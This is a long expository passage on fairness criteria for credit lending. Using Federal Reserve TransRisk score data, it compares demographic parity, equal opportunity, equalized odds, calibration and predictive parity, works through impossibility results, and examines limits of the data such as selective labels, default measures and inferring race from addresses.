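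Better prediction therefore cannot eliminate the cost of demographic parity in the case study, as it can for equal opportunity and equalized odds. A perfect score would reduce the cost of equal opportunity from 7.2% to zero but leave the cost of demographic parity at 38%. This is higher than the 30.2% that the paper reports for the real score, because a lender bound by demographic parity could not benefit fully from perfect prediction, as an unconstrained lender would. Equal opportunity's advantage over demographic parity would therefore grow as scores improved, at least with these base rates.

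### Counting any default as a default on this loan

The high cost of demographic parity also depends on the paper's use of default on any account as its outcome. For someone at the 620 cut-off, Hardt and colleagues put the chance of default at 18% on any account, but about 2% on an individual new loan. They chose the broader outcome because its higher default rate shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly.

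If a lender breaks even when 2% of its new loans go bad, a default costs it 98/2, or 49, times the profit on a repaid loan. The ratio of 82/18, or about 4.6, doesn't directly measure what a bank loses on a bad loan. It comes from counting trouble on all of a customer's accounts and assuming that the customary cut-off of 620 is exactly the break-even point. A bank might also use 620 for other reasons, such as a requirement imposed by whoever buys its loans.

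The choice of outcome also changes the gap between the groups. In the Federal Reserve's figures, 65.9% of black people and 22.6% of white people defaulted on at least one account, a gap of about 43 percentage points. By the narrower measure for individual new accounts, the default rates were 10.5% and 2.5%, a gap of 8 points. The ratio between the rates is larger by the narrower measure, however, with black borrowers' default rate about four times white borrowers' instead of about three times.

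If the outcome is repayment on new accounts and the break-even point is 98%, a lender with a perfect score would maximize profit under demographic parity by accepting 89.5% of each group, which is the repayment rate for black people. Everyone it accepted would repay, and it would keep 93% of its maximum profit, compared with 62% in the any-account version. The figure for all applicants would probably be lower, because some lender had already accepted the people with new accounts. The Federal Reserve has new-account outcomes for only 9,430 black people, compared with 18,274 for the any-account measure. The any-account outcome is less relevant to a particular loan but covers many more of the people a lender might refuse.

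### Offering everyone the same loan

The imaginary lender earns the same 18 units on every repaid loan, whereas real lenders charge riskier borrowers more. The Federal Reserve's tables on new loans divide people into three bands, with estimated denial rates of 41%, 20% and 8%. The average interest rates on bank car loans in these bands were 11.5%, 7.8% and 5.8%.

Higher interest lowers the break-even point. If the lender could earn 36 units on a repaid loan instead of 18 and still lost 82 on a default, it would break even at a repayment rate of 82/(82 + 36), or about 69%. It could then lend profitably to many people whom the case study's lender refuses, and some of the gap in true positive rates would become a gap in interest rates. The cost of fairness would also change, because the extra borrowers approved under equal opportunity would bring in more when they repaid. This assumes that the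 higher rate doesn't cause more defaults.

Equal opportunity only counts acceptances, so a bank could satisfy it exactly by accepting the same share of black and white applicants who would repay, while charging them different interest rates. Among borrowers in the band with the highest denial rate, black people paid an average of 14.1% on car loans from banks and white people paid 10.7%, while 4.6% of the loans to black people and 4.3% of the loans to white people went bad. These averages do not prove discrimination, since borrowers in the same band can differ in their scores, the size of their loans and the cars they buy.

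### The Google demonstration

Many readers know the case study through *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive web page by Wattenberg and colleagues. Google Research's blog post *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016) introduced it to the public with what it called a "fictional loan example". The web page uses synthetic applicants and no TransRisk data. Each applicant has a score from 0 to 100 and belongs to a blue or an orange group. Visitors can drag each group's cut-off and watch the profit change, or press a button for maximum profit, a single cut-off, demographic parity or equal opportunity. There is no button for equalized odds.

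People in the blue and orange groups are equally likely to repay, but their scores have different distributions. A lender that maximizes profit with a separate cut-off for each group holds the blue group to a higher standard. With the most profitable single cut-off, the orange group gets fewer loans, and orange people who would repay are at a disadvantage. Demographic parity gives both groups the same share of loans but puts blue people who would repay at a disadvantage. Under equal opportunity, people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in either group.

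In the demonstration, equal opportunity is "almost as profitable as demographic parity", whereas with the TransRisk data it is far more profitable. The main reason is probably that the demonstration's groups have equal base rates, though the lender's costs also differ, with a break-even point of 70% instead of 82%. When the same share of each group repays, even a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity, so the constraint doesn't inherently reduce profit as it did in the case study.

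## Why equal true positive rates and calibration come apart

In the two-group example, the lender accepted 90% of the repayers in group 1 and only 60% of those in group 2. It could defend these unequal true positive rates by pointing out that the borrowers it accepted repaid at nearly the same rate in both groups, that it used one cut-off for everyone, and that a given score meant the same chance of repayment in both groups.

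The formal name for that last property is calibration within groups. A score has it if the score is a predicted chance of repayment and the share of people who repay at each score matches that prediction in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a.

For instance, among people with a score of 0.8, 80% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 repay. TransRisk ranks are not probabilities, so they cannot meet this condition literally, but they can still meet its requirement that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. Hardt and colleagues call this requirement "matching frequencies". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without it, a lender has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently.

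The score in the two-group example is very close to calibrated. Its three cut-offs divide each group into four bands, and borrowers in the same band repay at almost the same rate in both groups.

| Score band | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the strict cut-off | 60 people, 93% repay | 15 people, 93% repay |
| Between strict and original | 20 people, 80% repay | 20 people, 80% repay |
| Between original and loose | 10 people, 60% repay | 20 people, 60% repay |
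| Below the loose cut-off | 10 people, 20% repay | 45 people, 18% repay |

The groups have different true positive rates, 90% and 60%, only because they differ in how many people fall in each band.

A related condition, predictive parity, applies to decisions. It requires that, in every group, accepted applicants repay at the same rate and the same share of refused applicants would have repaid. The example meets neither requirement. Accepted applicants repay 90% of the time in group 1 and 86% in group 2, and 40% of refused applicants in group 1 would have repaid, compared with 31% in group 2.

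### An identity that links the rates

Let π be a group's base rate and v the share of its accepted applicants who repay, also known as precision. Accepted repayers make up π × TPR of the group, and accepted defaulters make up (1 − π) × FPR. Among accepted applicants there are (1 − v)/v defaulters for every repayer, so

(1 − π) FPR / (π TPR) = (1 − v)/v,

which rearranges to

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − v)/v × TPR.

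This gives 4 × 1/9 × 90% = 40% for group 1 in the example and 1 × 1/6 × 60% = 10% for group 2, as expected.

If two groups have different base rates but the same true positive rate, false positive rate and precision, then everything in the equation except π/(1 − π) is equal for both groups, so both sides have to be zero. The lender must accept either no defaulters or no repayers. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in 2017 to show that error rates and predictive values cannot all be equal when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

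The conflict is large for the groups in the TransRisk data. The base rates of repayment in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) are 77.4% for white people and 34.1% for black people. A lender that accepted 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group would satisfy equalized odds, but 96% of its white borrowers would repay, compared with only 81% of its black borrowers.

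Equal opportunity is less restrictive because it does not constrain the false positive rates. A lender can equalize both true positive rates and precision if the group with the higher base rate has a false positive rate equal to the other group's multiplied by the ratio of the higher odds of repayment to the lower. In the two-group example, group 1's false positive rate would have to be four times group 2's. The lender that bought better data on group 2 achieved this when it accepted 45 repayers and 5 defaulters there. Both groups then had a true positive rate and a precision of 90%.

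Refusals still did not mean the same thing, however. Of the 20 people refused in group 1, 8 would have repaid, against 5 of the 50 refused in group 2. To see whether the lender could fix this too, let w be the share of refused applicants who would repay. If the lender accepts a share μ of the group, then π = μv + (1 − μ)w. Solving for μ and substituting it into TPR = μv/π gives

TPR = v/(v − w) × (1 − w/π).

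Suppose the share of accepted applicants who repay, v, and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, w, are the same in every group. Then the true positive rate is higher in groups with higher base rates, unless w is zero. So when base rates differ between groups, a lender can achieve both equal opportunity and full predictive parity only if it accepts everyone who would repay.

### The theorem for scores

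Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in response to a dispute about criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developers replied that its ratings were equally predictive for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether any score could satisfy both sides, and set out three conditions, given here for lending:

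- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for repayers, meaning that repayers have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for defaulters, meaning that defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are weaker than equalized odds for a score because they require only the averages to match, not the whole distributions. Even so, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

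The proof needs only two equations. If 10 people have a calibrated score of 0.8, then 8 of them repay, and their scores also add up to 8. The same holds at every other score, so the total of a group's scores equals its number of repayers. Write x for the average score of defaulters and y for that of repayers. For each group,

(1 − π)x + πy = π.

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. With the base rates from the example, the equations are 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.8 for group 1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group 2. The second equation gives y = 1 − x, and substituting this into the first gives 0.8 − 0.6x = 0.8. So x is 0 and y is 1, and every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

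The example's actual score is far from balanced between the groups. If each person's score is the repayment rate of their band, repayers average 0.86 in group 1 and 0.69 in group 2, while defaulters average 0.55 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 2.

When base rates are equal, some score can meet all three conditions, but a particular score may still fail. The simplest score that meets them gives everybody the base rate, which is useless for choosing borrowers. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions as well as scores, and it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms because it doesn't depend on how the score is produced. They don't recommend which condition to give up.

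Dropping the requirement of balance for defaulters is enough to remove the contradiction. If repayers average 0.9 in both groups, a calibrated score can satisfy the equation with defaulters averaging 0.4 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2. But whether a lender can build such a score depends on its data.

### The objection from marginal applicants

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the impossibility results matter less than they seem to, because they regard the conflicting criteria as poor measures of fairness. They object mainly that an error rate averages over people far from the cut-off as well as people near it. If the distribution of risk differs between groups, these error rates will differ even when the lender knows everyone's exact risk and applies the same standard to all.

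The earlier example of groups L and H fits this description. Each person's score is their true chance of repayment, and the lender accepts everyone who scores above 70%.

| | Group L | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 30% | 51% |
| True positive rate | 51% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 9% | 22% |
| Accepted applicants who repay | 85% | 86% |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 35% | 47% |

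Every row of the table differs between the groups, even though the lender held applicants with the same risk to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. An auditor checking whether a lender holds one group to a higher standard would need to look at the applicants right at the cut-off, who in this example repay 70% of the time in both groups.

The objection also applies to predictive parity. A calibrated score does not guarantee it, because the repayment rates among the people a lender accepts and among those it refuses depend on how many people in the group score near the cut-off and how many score far from it.

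Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same risk threshold to everyone. They argue that equalizing error rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. Borrowers who default pay fees and penalties and find it harder to get credit later. Much of the wider harm, such as a foreclosure's effect on neighbouring homes, falls on their own community. When the lender in the two-group example lowered group 2's cut-off to satisfy equal opportunity, it gave loans to 15 more repayers and 10 more defaulters. Whether group 2 is better off depends on how much defaulting harms those 10 compared with how much the loans help the 15. Corbett-Davies and Goel do allow for exceptions, such as in banking, where different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

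The lender still wrongly refuses repayers in group 2 four times as often as repayers in group 1, and it does not help them that other people with the same score often default. Hardt and colleagues add that uncertainty makes the score more closely related to group membership than the outcome is. In the example, the groups' repayment rates differ by 30 percentage points, but the shares the lender accepts differ by 45. The extra 15 points arise because the lender cannot tell repayers from defaulters in group 2.

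This reply weakens the appeal to "true risk", though it doesn't refute the statistical point. A 60% chance of repayment describes what the lender knows about an applicant, and better data might show that some applicants given that chance will almost certainly repay and others almost certainly won't. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a lender could exploit this. A bank that wants to avoid minority applicants could score people by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. Suppose half the residents of a neighbourhood have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half 40%. The bank gives all of them 65% and refuses them all. If minority and majority residents of each neighbourhood repay at similar rates, the score is calibrated within groups even though the bank has turned away many excellent borrowers, so calibration alone is weak evidence of fairness.

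Supporters of equal true positive rates and supporters of calibration both want lenders to predict better, but they disagree about who should bear the harm from the remaining errors. Whether morality requires either criterion is a separate question.

### TransRisk scores fail both tests

No score can pass both tests under these conditions, and TransRisk fails both. The case study showed that using the same cut-off for everyone gives black applicants a lower true positive rate than white applicants.

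To check calibration, Federal Reserve staff calculated "performance residuals". At each half-point of the score, they took a group's default rate and subtracted the default rate of everybody with that score, then averaged the differences over all score levels. A positive residual means that the group defaulted more often than its scores predicted. The table uses the any-account measure of default.

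| | Actual default rate | Rate predicted from TransRisk | TransRisk residual | VantageScore residual | Residual for the Federal Reserve's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 65.9% | 60.3% | +5.6 | +6.0 | +4.7 |
| Hispanic | 42.0% | 40.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| White | 22.6% | 23.6% | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Asian | 18.2% | 20.3% | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.6 |

All three scores show the same pattern, so the cause is probably not a quirk of TransUnion's model. The pattern also extends beyond race. People in low-income neighbourhoods had a TransRisk residual of +5.2, almost as high as that of black people.

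The 5.6-point gap is between black people and the whole population. The gap between black and white people is 6.6 points. The staff tested whether other differences between the groups could explain it. When they adjusted for age, sex and marital status, the gap rose slightly, to 6.9. When they also adjusted for neighbourhood income, an estimate of the person's own income and the neighbourhood's average credit score, it fell to 4.7. The text of the Federal Reserve's study describes this as a fall from 5.6 to 4.7, but the table behind it starts from 6.6. The staff had no data on wealth, employment history or education, which might account for some of the remaining gap.

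They considered two other explanations for the residual. One was that the outcome counted unpaid bills that had nothing to do with borrowing, such as medical and utility debts. Excluding these debts reduced the residual for black people by only about 0.1 points. The other was that black borrowers got worse loans. They paid higher interest than white borrowers in the same score band, and the larger payments could cause defaults. If so, the residual would partly measure how lenders treated people after scoring them.

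The error is larger in relative terms for individual new loans, where black borrowers' default rate was 10.5%, a third higher than the 7.9% predicted from their scores. Their rate of default on any account was only about 9% higher than predicted.

These residuals undermine the claim that a single cut-off applies a single standard of risk. If the average residuals hold at the score where 82% of all people repay, black applicants with that score would repay about 76% of the time and white applicants 83%. The true gap at that score could be larger or smaller, since the averages cover the whole scale and half of all black people score below 20. Newer credit records, on which researchers have run similar tests, could also differ.

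Correcting either failure would worsen the other. To correct the calibration error, a lender would raise the cut-off for black applicants, as the maximum profit rule does, and so reject even more black applicants who would have repaid. Lowering the cut-off to equalize true positive rates would move the lender further from a common standard of risk.

This is a problem for the principle of treating people with the same risk alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate that principle with COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, where women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. They conclude that a fair tool should take sex into account, which would spare low-risk women from detention. The same reasoning applied to TransRisk would have lenders take race into account, which American law forbids, and refuse more black applicants.

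### Two worlds with the same statistics

The gap in true positive rates is not enough to determine its cause. It could come from profiling by race, or from something like wealth, which affects repayment and differs between the groups. Hardt and colleagues imagine two worlds, one for each explanation, and show how both can produce the same statistics.

In this construction, Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default, and the groups A = 1 and A = −1 each make up half the population.

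In the profiling world, 88% of group 1 repay and 12% of group −1. The lender sees a measure of each person's financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus random noise from a standard bell curve. Activity is therefore related to group only through repayment. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone repays are e^(2A), from their group, multiplied by e^(2X₂), from their activity. The product is e^(2(A + X₂)), so the most accurate score is

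R* = A + X₂.

Two people with identical financial activity get scores that differ by 2 because they belong to different groups. If both have an activity of 0, the person in group 1 has an 88% chance of repaying and the person in group −1 has a 12% chance.

In the wealth world, the lender sees each person's income, X₃, and the odds of repayment are e^(2X₃) whatever the group. The most accurate score is simply

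R* = X₃.

In group 1, 88% of people have incomes drawn from a bell curve centred on 2, and the other 12% from one centred on 0. In group −1, 88% have incomes drawn from a bell curve centred on −2, and the other 12% from one centred on 0.

The scores in the profiling world have exactly these distributions. A repayer in group 1 scores 1 + 1 plus noise, so repayers' scores follow a bell curve centred on 2. A defaulter in group 1 scores 1 − 1 plus noise, so defaulters' scores are centred on 0. Repayers make up 88% of the group. The distributions for group −1 also match, and in both worlds the odds of repayment at a given score R* are e^(2R*). Group, score and outcome therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds.

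Subtracting A from the most accurate score makes it satisfy equalized odds. The table compares the two scores for a lender that accepts everyone who scores above zero, and its figures are the same in both worlds.

| | Most accurate score, R* | Corrected score, R* − A |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group 1 and group −1 | 98% and 50% | 84% and 84% |
| False positive rate, group 1 and group −1 | 50% and 2% | 16% and 16% |
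| Accepted applicants who repay, group 1 and group −1 | 94% and 75% | 98% and 42% |

In the profiling world, the corrected score depends only on financial activity, so the correction appears to end discrimination. In the wealth world, the same correction means that people in group 1 need an income above 1 while people in group −1 need only an income above −1, which looks like strong affirmative action. Someone who sees only score, group and outcome can't tell which of these the lender has done.

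Calibration does not help distinguish the two worlds, because the most accurate score is calibrated in both, including the one where it relies on profiling. Hardt and colleagues see calibration as a sign that the score already uses everything group membership reveals about repayment, which is different from protecting anyone against discrimination.

Even a list of the features may not be enough to choose between the two explanations. If an analyst has data on group, activity and income, and income always equals the sum of the other two, both explanations still fit the data. The analyst also has to know what the features mean and what causes what.

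The public TransRisk tables contain only score, group and outcome, so nobody can use them to find out whether the score profiles people by race. The Federal Reserve had the credit files. Its staff refitted their own scoring model using people of a single race, so that any factor that had worked purely as a stand-in for race would lose its weight. Scores barely changed. When they did the same for age, they found that length of credit history had partly been a stand-in for age, so the method can detect the problem. The result on race is good evidence against profiling in the Federal Reserve's model, but weaker evidence about TransRisk, which has a different formula. It also leaves open whether past discrimination produced some of the differences in people's credit files.

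### Decisions with equal predictive values

A lender might choose predictive parity over equal true positive rates. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) works out the most accurate way to achieve predictive parity and tries it on the TransRisk data.

Their method looks at pairs (v, w), where v is again the share of accepted applicants who repay and w the share of refused applicants who would have. For each group, they find every pair the lender could achieve with its score:

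1. They fix the share of the group that the lender accepts. The equation π = μv + (1 − μ)w then confines the possible pairs to a straight line.
2. The best pair on that line comes from accepting the people with the highest scores, with a lottery at the cut-off if several people share the same score. Mixing this rule with a pure lottery gives worse pairs on the line.
3. Repeating this for every acceptance share traces out the group's whole region of achievable pairs.

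Predictive parity requires a pair (v, w) that lies in every group's region. Accepted applicants must repay at a rate v above their group's average, and refused applicants at a rate w below it. The base rates are 77.4% for white applicants and 34.1% for black applicants, so v must be above 77.4% and w below 34.1%. Benger and Ligett prove that the most accurate pair is on the edge of the regions' overlap, and they give an algorithm that searches along that edge.

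They apply this to white and black people only. They score each person by the repayment rate of people in the same group with the same TransRisk rank, which makes the scores calibrated within groups by construction. They count both kinds of mistake equally, so the unconstrained lender accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, a much looser standard than the 82% in the 2016 case study. The last row of the table is an estimate based on their figures and the Federal Reserve's base rates, and doesn't appear in their paper.

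| | No constraint | Predictive parity, most accurate | Predictive parity, closest to equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.2% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted applicants who repay | White 91%, black 79% | 91% in both | 93% in both |
| Refused applicants who would repay | White 20%, black 13% | 23% in both | 26% in both |
| True positive rate | White 95%, black 74% | White 94%, black 42% | White 92%, black 33% |

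The unconstrained column shows the marginal-applicant problem in real data. The lender judges applicants by the actual repayment rate for their group and score, and applies the same 50% standard to everyone. The groups still differ by 12 points in how often accepted applicants repay and by about 21 points in true positive rate.

Predictive parity reduces accuracy by only 1.4 points, but most of the harm falls on black applicants who would repay. To raise the repayment rate of accepted black applicants from 79% to 91%, the lender has to use a much stricter cut-off for them, and their true positive rate falls from about 74% to 42%. A plain cut-off for white applicants would leave too few repayers among those refused to match the black group, so the lender has to make its decisions about white applicants deliberately worse, sometimes refusing a better risk and accepting a worse one. Benger and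 Ligett warn that with more than two groups the regions may not overlap at all, and the lender could then achieve predictive parity only by accepting or refusing everyone in at least one group.

To reduce the conflict, they look for the rule with predictive parity that comes closest to equalized odds, shown in the last column. It is nearly as accurate as the best rule, but black repayers do even worse under it, with only about a third accepted. The measure of closeness averages the gaps in error rates over everybody in the data. White defaulters make up about 20% of the data and black repayers about 4%, so accepting fewer white defaulters shrinks the average gap more than refusing more black repayers widens it.

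## What the data cannot say about groups' scores

Benger and Ligett could calculate those rates from three small files because their rules use only score and race. The TransRisk tables cover 201 score levels, four groups and two outcomes, and they determine the share of people in each of the 1,608 combinations. A researcher can add up the relevant shares to get the acceptance rate, both error rates and the profit for any rule based on score and group.

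The tables do not break down each racial group's scores by anything else, such as age. This matters because scores rise steeply with age. In the Federal Reserve's separate tables by age, people under 30 averaged 34.3 and people aged 62 or over averaged 68.1. Nobody can work out the scores of young black people from the tables by race and by age, since many sets of scores for the smaller groups would produce the same totals.

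The Federal Reserve's staff had the individual records, so they could separate the two effects. They fitted a regression to white people's scores and used it to predict the scores of the other groups. The difference between actual and predicted scores is the part of the gap that their controls did not explain. Each row in the table below adds to the controls in the rows above it.

| Difference from the white average, in points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
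|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | −28.3 | −15.7 | +0.9 |
| Age, sex and marital status | −22.8 | −9.6 | +6.8 |
| Neighborhood income | −20.0 | −7.8 | +6.4 |
| Estimate of the person's own income | −18.7 | −6.7 | +5.5 |
| Average score in the neighborhood | −13.4 | −3.9 | +5.5 |

The distributions for Asian and white people look almost the same in the public tables, but Asian people score nearly 7 points higher than white people of the same age, sex and marital status. All the controls together, including one for neighborhood, remove about half of the gap between black and white people and three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people. The remaining gaps do not measure discrimination, because the analysis lacked data on wealth, employment and education. The neighborhood control could also hide some discrimination if past discrimination lowered the scores of whole neighborhoods.

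The tables also omit sampling errors. These are small for a whole group. The black repayment rate of 34.1%, based on 18,274 people, has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. The errors are much larger at a single score. On the Federal Reserve's own score, 6.9% of black people rank between 40 and 50, or about 63 people with clear outcomes at each half-point. If 82% of them repay, the standard error is about 5 points, compared with 1.5 for white people. A gap of a few points between two groups' repayment curves at one score is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, although a gap that persists over a wide range of scores is firmer evidence.

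### People the tables leave out

The tables cover people with credit files, but simulations usually treat them all as loan applicants. Only about a third of those with scores (78,015 of 232,467) opened an account in the second half of 2003 that the Federal Reserve could later classify as good or bad. People aged 62 or over were 19% of those with scores but only 13% of these new borrowers. The share of people who took out new credit rose with the score and then fell, which the Federal Reserve attributes to people with very high scores having less need to borrow. Some people with low scores don't apply because they expect a refusal. A real lender's applicants could therefore have quite different scores and base rates from the people in the tables, and the differences could vary by group.

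Other people never received a score. The Federal Reserve says about 20% of its sample had neither commercial score, but its own counts give 17%. Most people with an account but no score could use the account without being legally responsible for the debt. Young people and black people were less likely to have scores. Among black people, 18% lacked at least one score, compared with 9% of white people. This comparison is uncertain because the Federal Reserve did not know the race of 68% of the people without both scores.

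A lender could satisfy equal opportunity among the people in the tables but not among everyone with a credit file. Suppose it accepts 60% of the repayers in each group in the tables and refuses everyone the tables omit because they have no score. If the people without scores would repay at the same rate as the scored people in their group, the lender would accept about 49% of all black repayers and 55% of all white repayers.

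### Outcomes depend on the credit people had

A lender normally learns outcomes only for the people it accepts, a problem known as selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly this affects measurements of equal opportunity. If a lender calculates true positive rates using only the people it accepted, the rate is 100% for every group by definition. The lender will therefore always find no gap between groups, however unfair its decisions are.

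Valdrighi and colleagues show that filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can distort the comparison between groups, even if the prediction errors are equally large in both. Suppose a lender refuses 78% of applicants in one group and 35% in another, and overestimates the repayment rate of the refused applicants by 5 percentage points in each. It will overestimate the first group's overall repayment rate by 3.9 points and the second's by 1.75, so its estimate of the gap between them will be wrong by about 2 points.

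The TransRisk tables avoid the worst of this problem because they record how people handled debts to any lender. This is their main advantage over one bank's records.

Other lenders had already decided who got which debts. Lenders opened new accounts for 17.9% of the people in the bottom fifth of scores, and about 16% of those accounts went bad. The Federal Reserve found that about 53% of all accounts held by people in that fifth, old and new, went bad. Lenders may have picked the better risks among people with low scores, and some of the older accounts may already have been in trouble. Neither figure shows what would happen if a lender accepted everyone in the bottom fifth. The Federal Reserve expects that people refused credit would have done worse than people who received it, so default would fall more steeply as scores rise if the data included them.

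The any-account measure also depends on how many accounts a person has. If each account independently has a 2% chance of going bad, someone with 15 accounts has a 26% chance of at least one bad account, compared with 10% for someone with 5. The groups had different kinds of credit. Black people were less likely than others to have a credit card or a mortgage and much more likely to have medical or other debt in collection. Part of the difference between two groups' repayment curves could therefore come from what they owed and to whom. That part would not appear if both groups took out a new loan on the same terms.

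### Five ways to count defaults

The public repayment curves use only the any-account measure, but the Federal Reserve calculated default rates in four other ways. The existing-account measure covers accounts opened by June 2003, and the new-account measure covers those opened in the next six months. Both exclude public records such as court judgments. The random-account measure is the share of a person's accounts that default. The modified new-account measure is the narrower count of individual new accounts described in the discussion of the 2016 case study.

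| Measure | Everyone | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any account (people) | 28.0% | 22.6% | 65.9% | 42.0% | 18.2% | 2.9 |
| Existing account (people) | 20.0% | 15.8% | 54.1% | 31.9% | 13.1% | 3.4 |
| Random account (share of accounts) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 33.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% | 3.6 |
| New account (people) | 7.2% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 4.2 |
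| Modified new account (accounts) | 3.4% | 2.5% | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 4.2 |

The groups rank in the same order on every measure, so the tables support the claim that black people with credit files had more serious payment trouble than white people in this period. The tables do not establish how large the gap was, because a researcher could make it look large or fairly small depending on the measure chosen.

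All five measures come from the same 18 months in 2003 and 2004. The Federal Reserve describes this as a relatively favorable period for the economy and warns that borrowers might do worse in a less favorable one.

### People who were neither good nor bad

The repayment curves leave out people with mixed payment records. The public score distributions probably include them, but the files themselves do not show whether they do.

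If so, the usual method for deriving the distribution of repayers' scores gives too much weight to scores at which many people have no clear outcome. Suppose a group has 50 people with low scores and 50 with high scores.

| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 |
| With a clear outcome | 40 | 48 |
| Repayers among them | 20 (50%) | 46 (96%) |
| Repayers by the usual method | 25 | 47.9 |

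If the lender accepts everyone with a high score, it accepts 46 of the 66 people who actually repay, so its true positive rate is 70%. The usual method estimates this rate at 66%. The error could differ between groups, because black people with scores were more likely than white people to have no clear outcome.

If both files cover the same people, multiplying the two curves at each score and adding up the results should give each group's published repayment rate (34.1% for black people, for example). A clear difference would suggest that the files do not cover the same people, although smoothing of the repayment curve could cause a small difference.

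Even if the files match perfectly, it is unclear how to count people with mixed records. If all of them count as repayers, the repayment rate is 44% for black people with scores and 80% for white people. If they all count as defaulters, the rates are 29% and 69%. The first assumption is probably closer to a lender's view, since someone who was 60 days late but never 90 may well have caught up. That assumption narrows the gap from 43 points to 36.

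### Race from records and race from addresses

Inferring race from the makeup of each person's census block nearly halves the measured gap in average scores between black and white people, because the method captures only differences between blocks. Suppose a block has 50 black residents whose scores average 30 and 50 white residents whose scores average 50. The method gives every resident a weight of one half in each group, so both groups average 40 on this block and the 20-point gap disappears.

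Using addresses to infer race also narrows the gap in repayment. By this method, the any-account default rate is 47.4% for black people and 24.5% for white people, a gap of 23 points instead of 43. The adjusted gap in scores is even more sensitive to the method. After all the controls in the first table, 13.4 points of the difference between black and white people remain with the Social Security records, but only 2.5 with addresses. Someone who had only addresses might conclude that age, income and location explain nearly all of the gap in scores.

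An earlier study by Fair Isaac used about 800,000 credit records from TransUnion but had no data on race, so it compared ZIP codes where at least 70% of residents were black or Hispanic with other areas. Low scores were about twice as common in the mostly black or Hispanic ZIP codes. The Federal Reserve, using data on individuals' race, found that black people were more than three times as likely as white people to be in the lowest fifth of scores.

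The Social Security labels are therefore far better for comparing black and white people. Results from these tables should not be compared with those of an audit that infers race from addresses, because the difference in method alone could produce a large gap between them.

### What a density of ranks shows

Many papers plot the density of each group's scores and describe its shape. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (Khalili, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) observes that the density falls as scores rise for black people, rises for white people and is nearly flat for the two groups together. The combined density is nearly flat because the Federal Reserve ranked everyone together, which spreads people evenly across the scores regardless of their creditworthiness. The rising density for white people also follows largely from the ranking. If black and Hispanic people are overrepresented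 at low ranks, white people, as the largest remaining group, have to be underrepresented there.

A density of ranks compares a group with the whole population. If 30% of a group is in the population's lowest tenth, the group's density there is three times the population's. The density does not show how the group's original scores were distributed.

The difference can be large. The Federal Reserve's study reproduces FICO's national distribution of scores, so we can estimate how each group's scores would be distributed on that scale. The estimates below assume that FICO scores rank people in the same order as the Federal Reserve's own score, and that each group is spread evenly within each tenth of the population.

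| FICO score | Equivalent ranks | Everyone | Black (estimate) | White (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 0–2 | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 500–549 | 2–7 | 5% | 15% | 4% |
| 550–599 | 7–15 | 8% | 20% | 6% |
| 600–649 | 15–27 | 12% | 22% | 10% |
| 650–699 | 27–42 | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| 700–749 | 42–60 | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| 750–799 | 60–87 | 27% | 8% | 31% |
| 800 or more | 87–100 | 13% | 3% | 15% |

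On the rank scale, black people are most concentrated at the bottom, with 30% in the lowest tenth, 23% in the second and 15% in the third. On the FICO scale, their most common scores are around 600. Both can be true of the same people because the two scales put them in the same order but space their scores differently. The tables therefore cannot show whether a group's scores have one peak or two, which way they are skewed, or whether a bell curve fits them.

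The scale of the scores does not affect results that depend only on their order, such as the true and false positive rates at each cut-off, the ROC curve and the share of a group scoring below a given person. It does affect averages, variances and distances in points.

This affects one of Khalili and colleagues' results. They study a lender or employer that selects a fixed number of people by a lottery in which the odds rise exponentially with the score, to protect applicants' privacy. They prove that the lottery can exactly satisfy equal opportunity if qualified people in one group have the higher average score, but qualified people in the other group are more likely to win when the top scorer always wins. They report that the credit data meet both conditions when they compare Asian applicants with white and Hispanic applicants combined.

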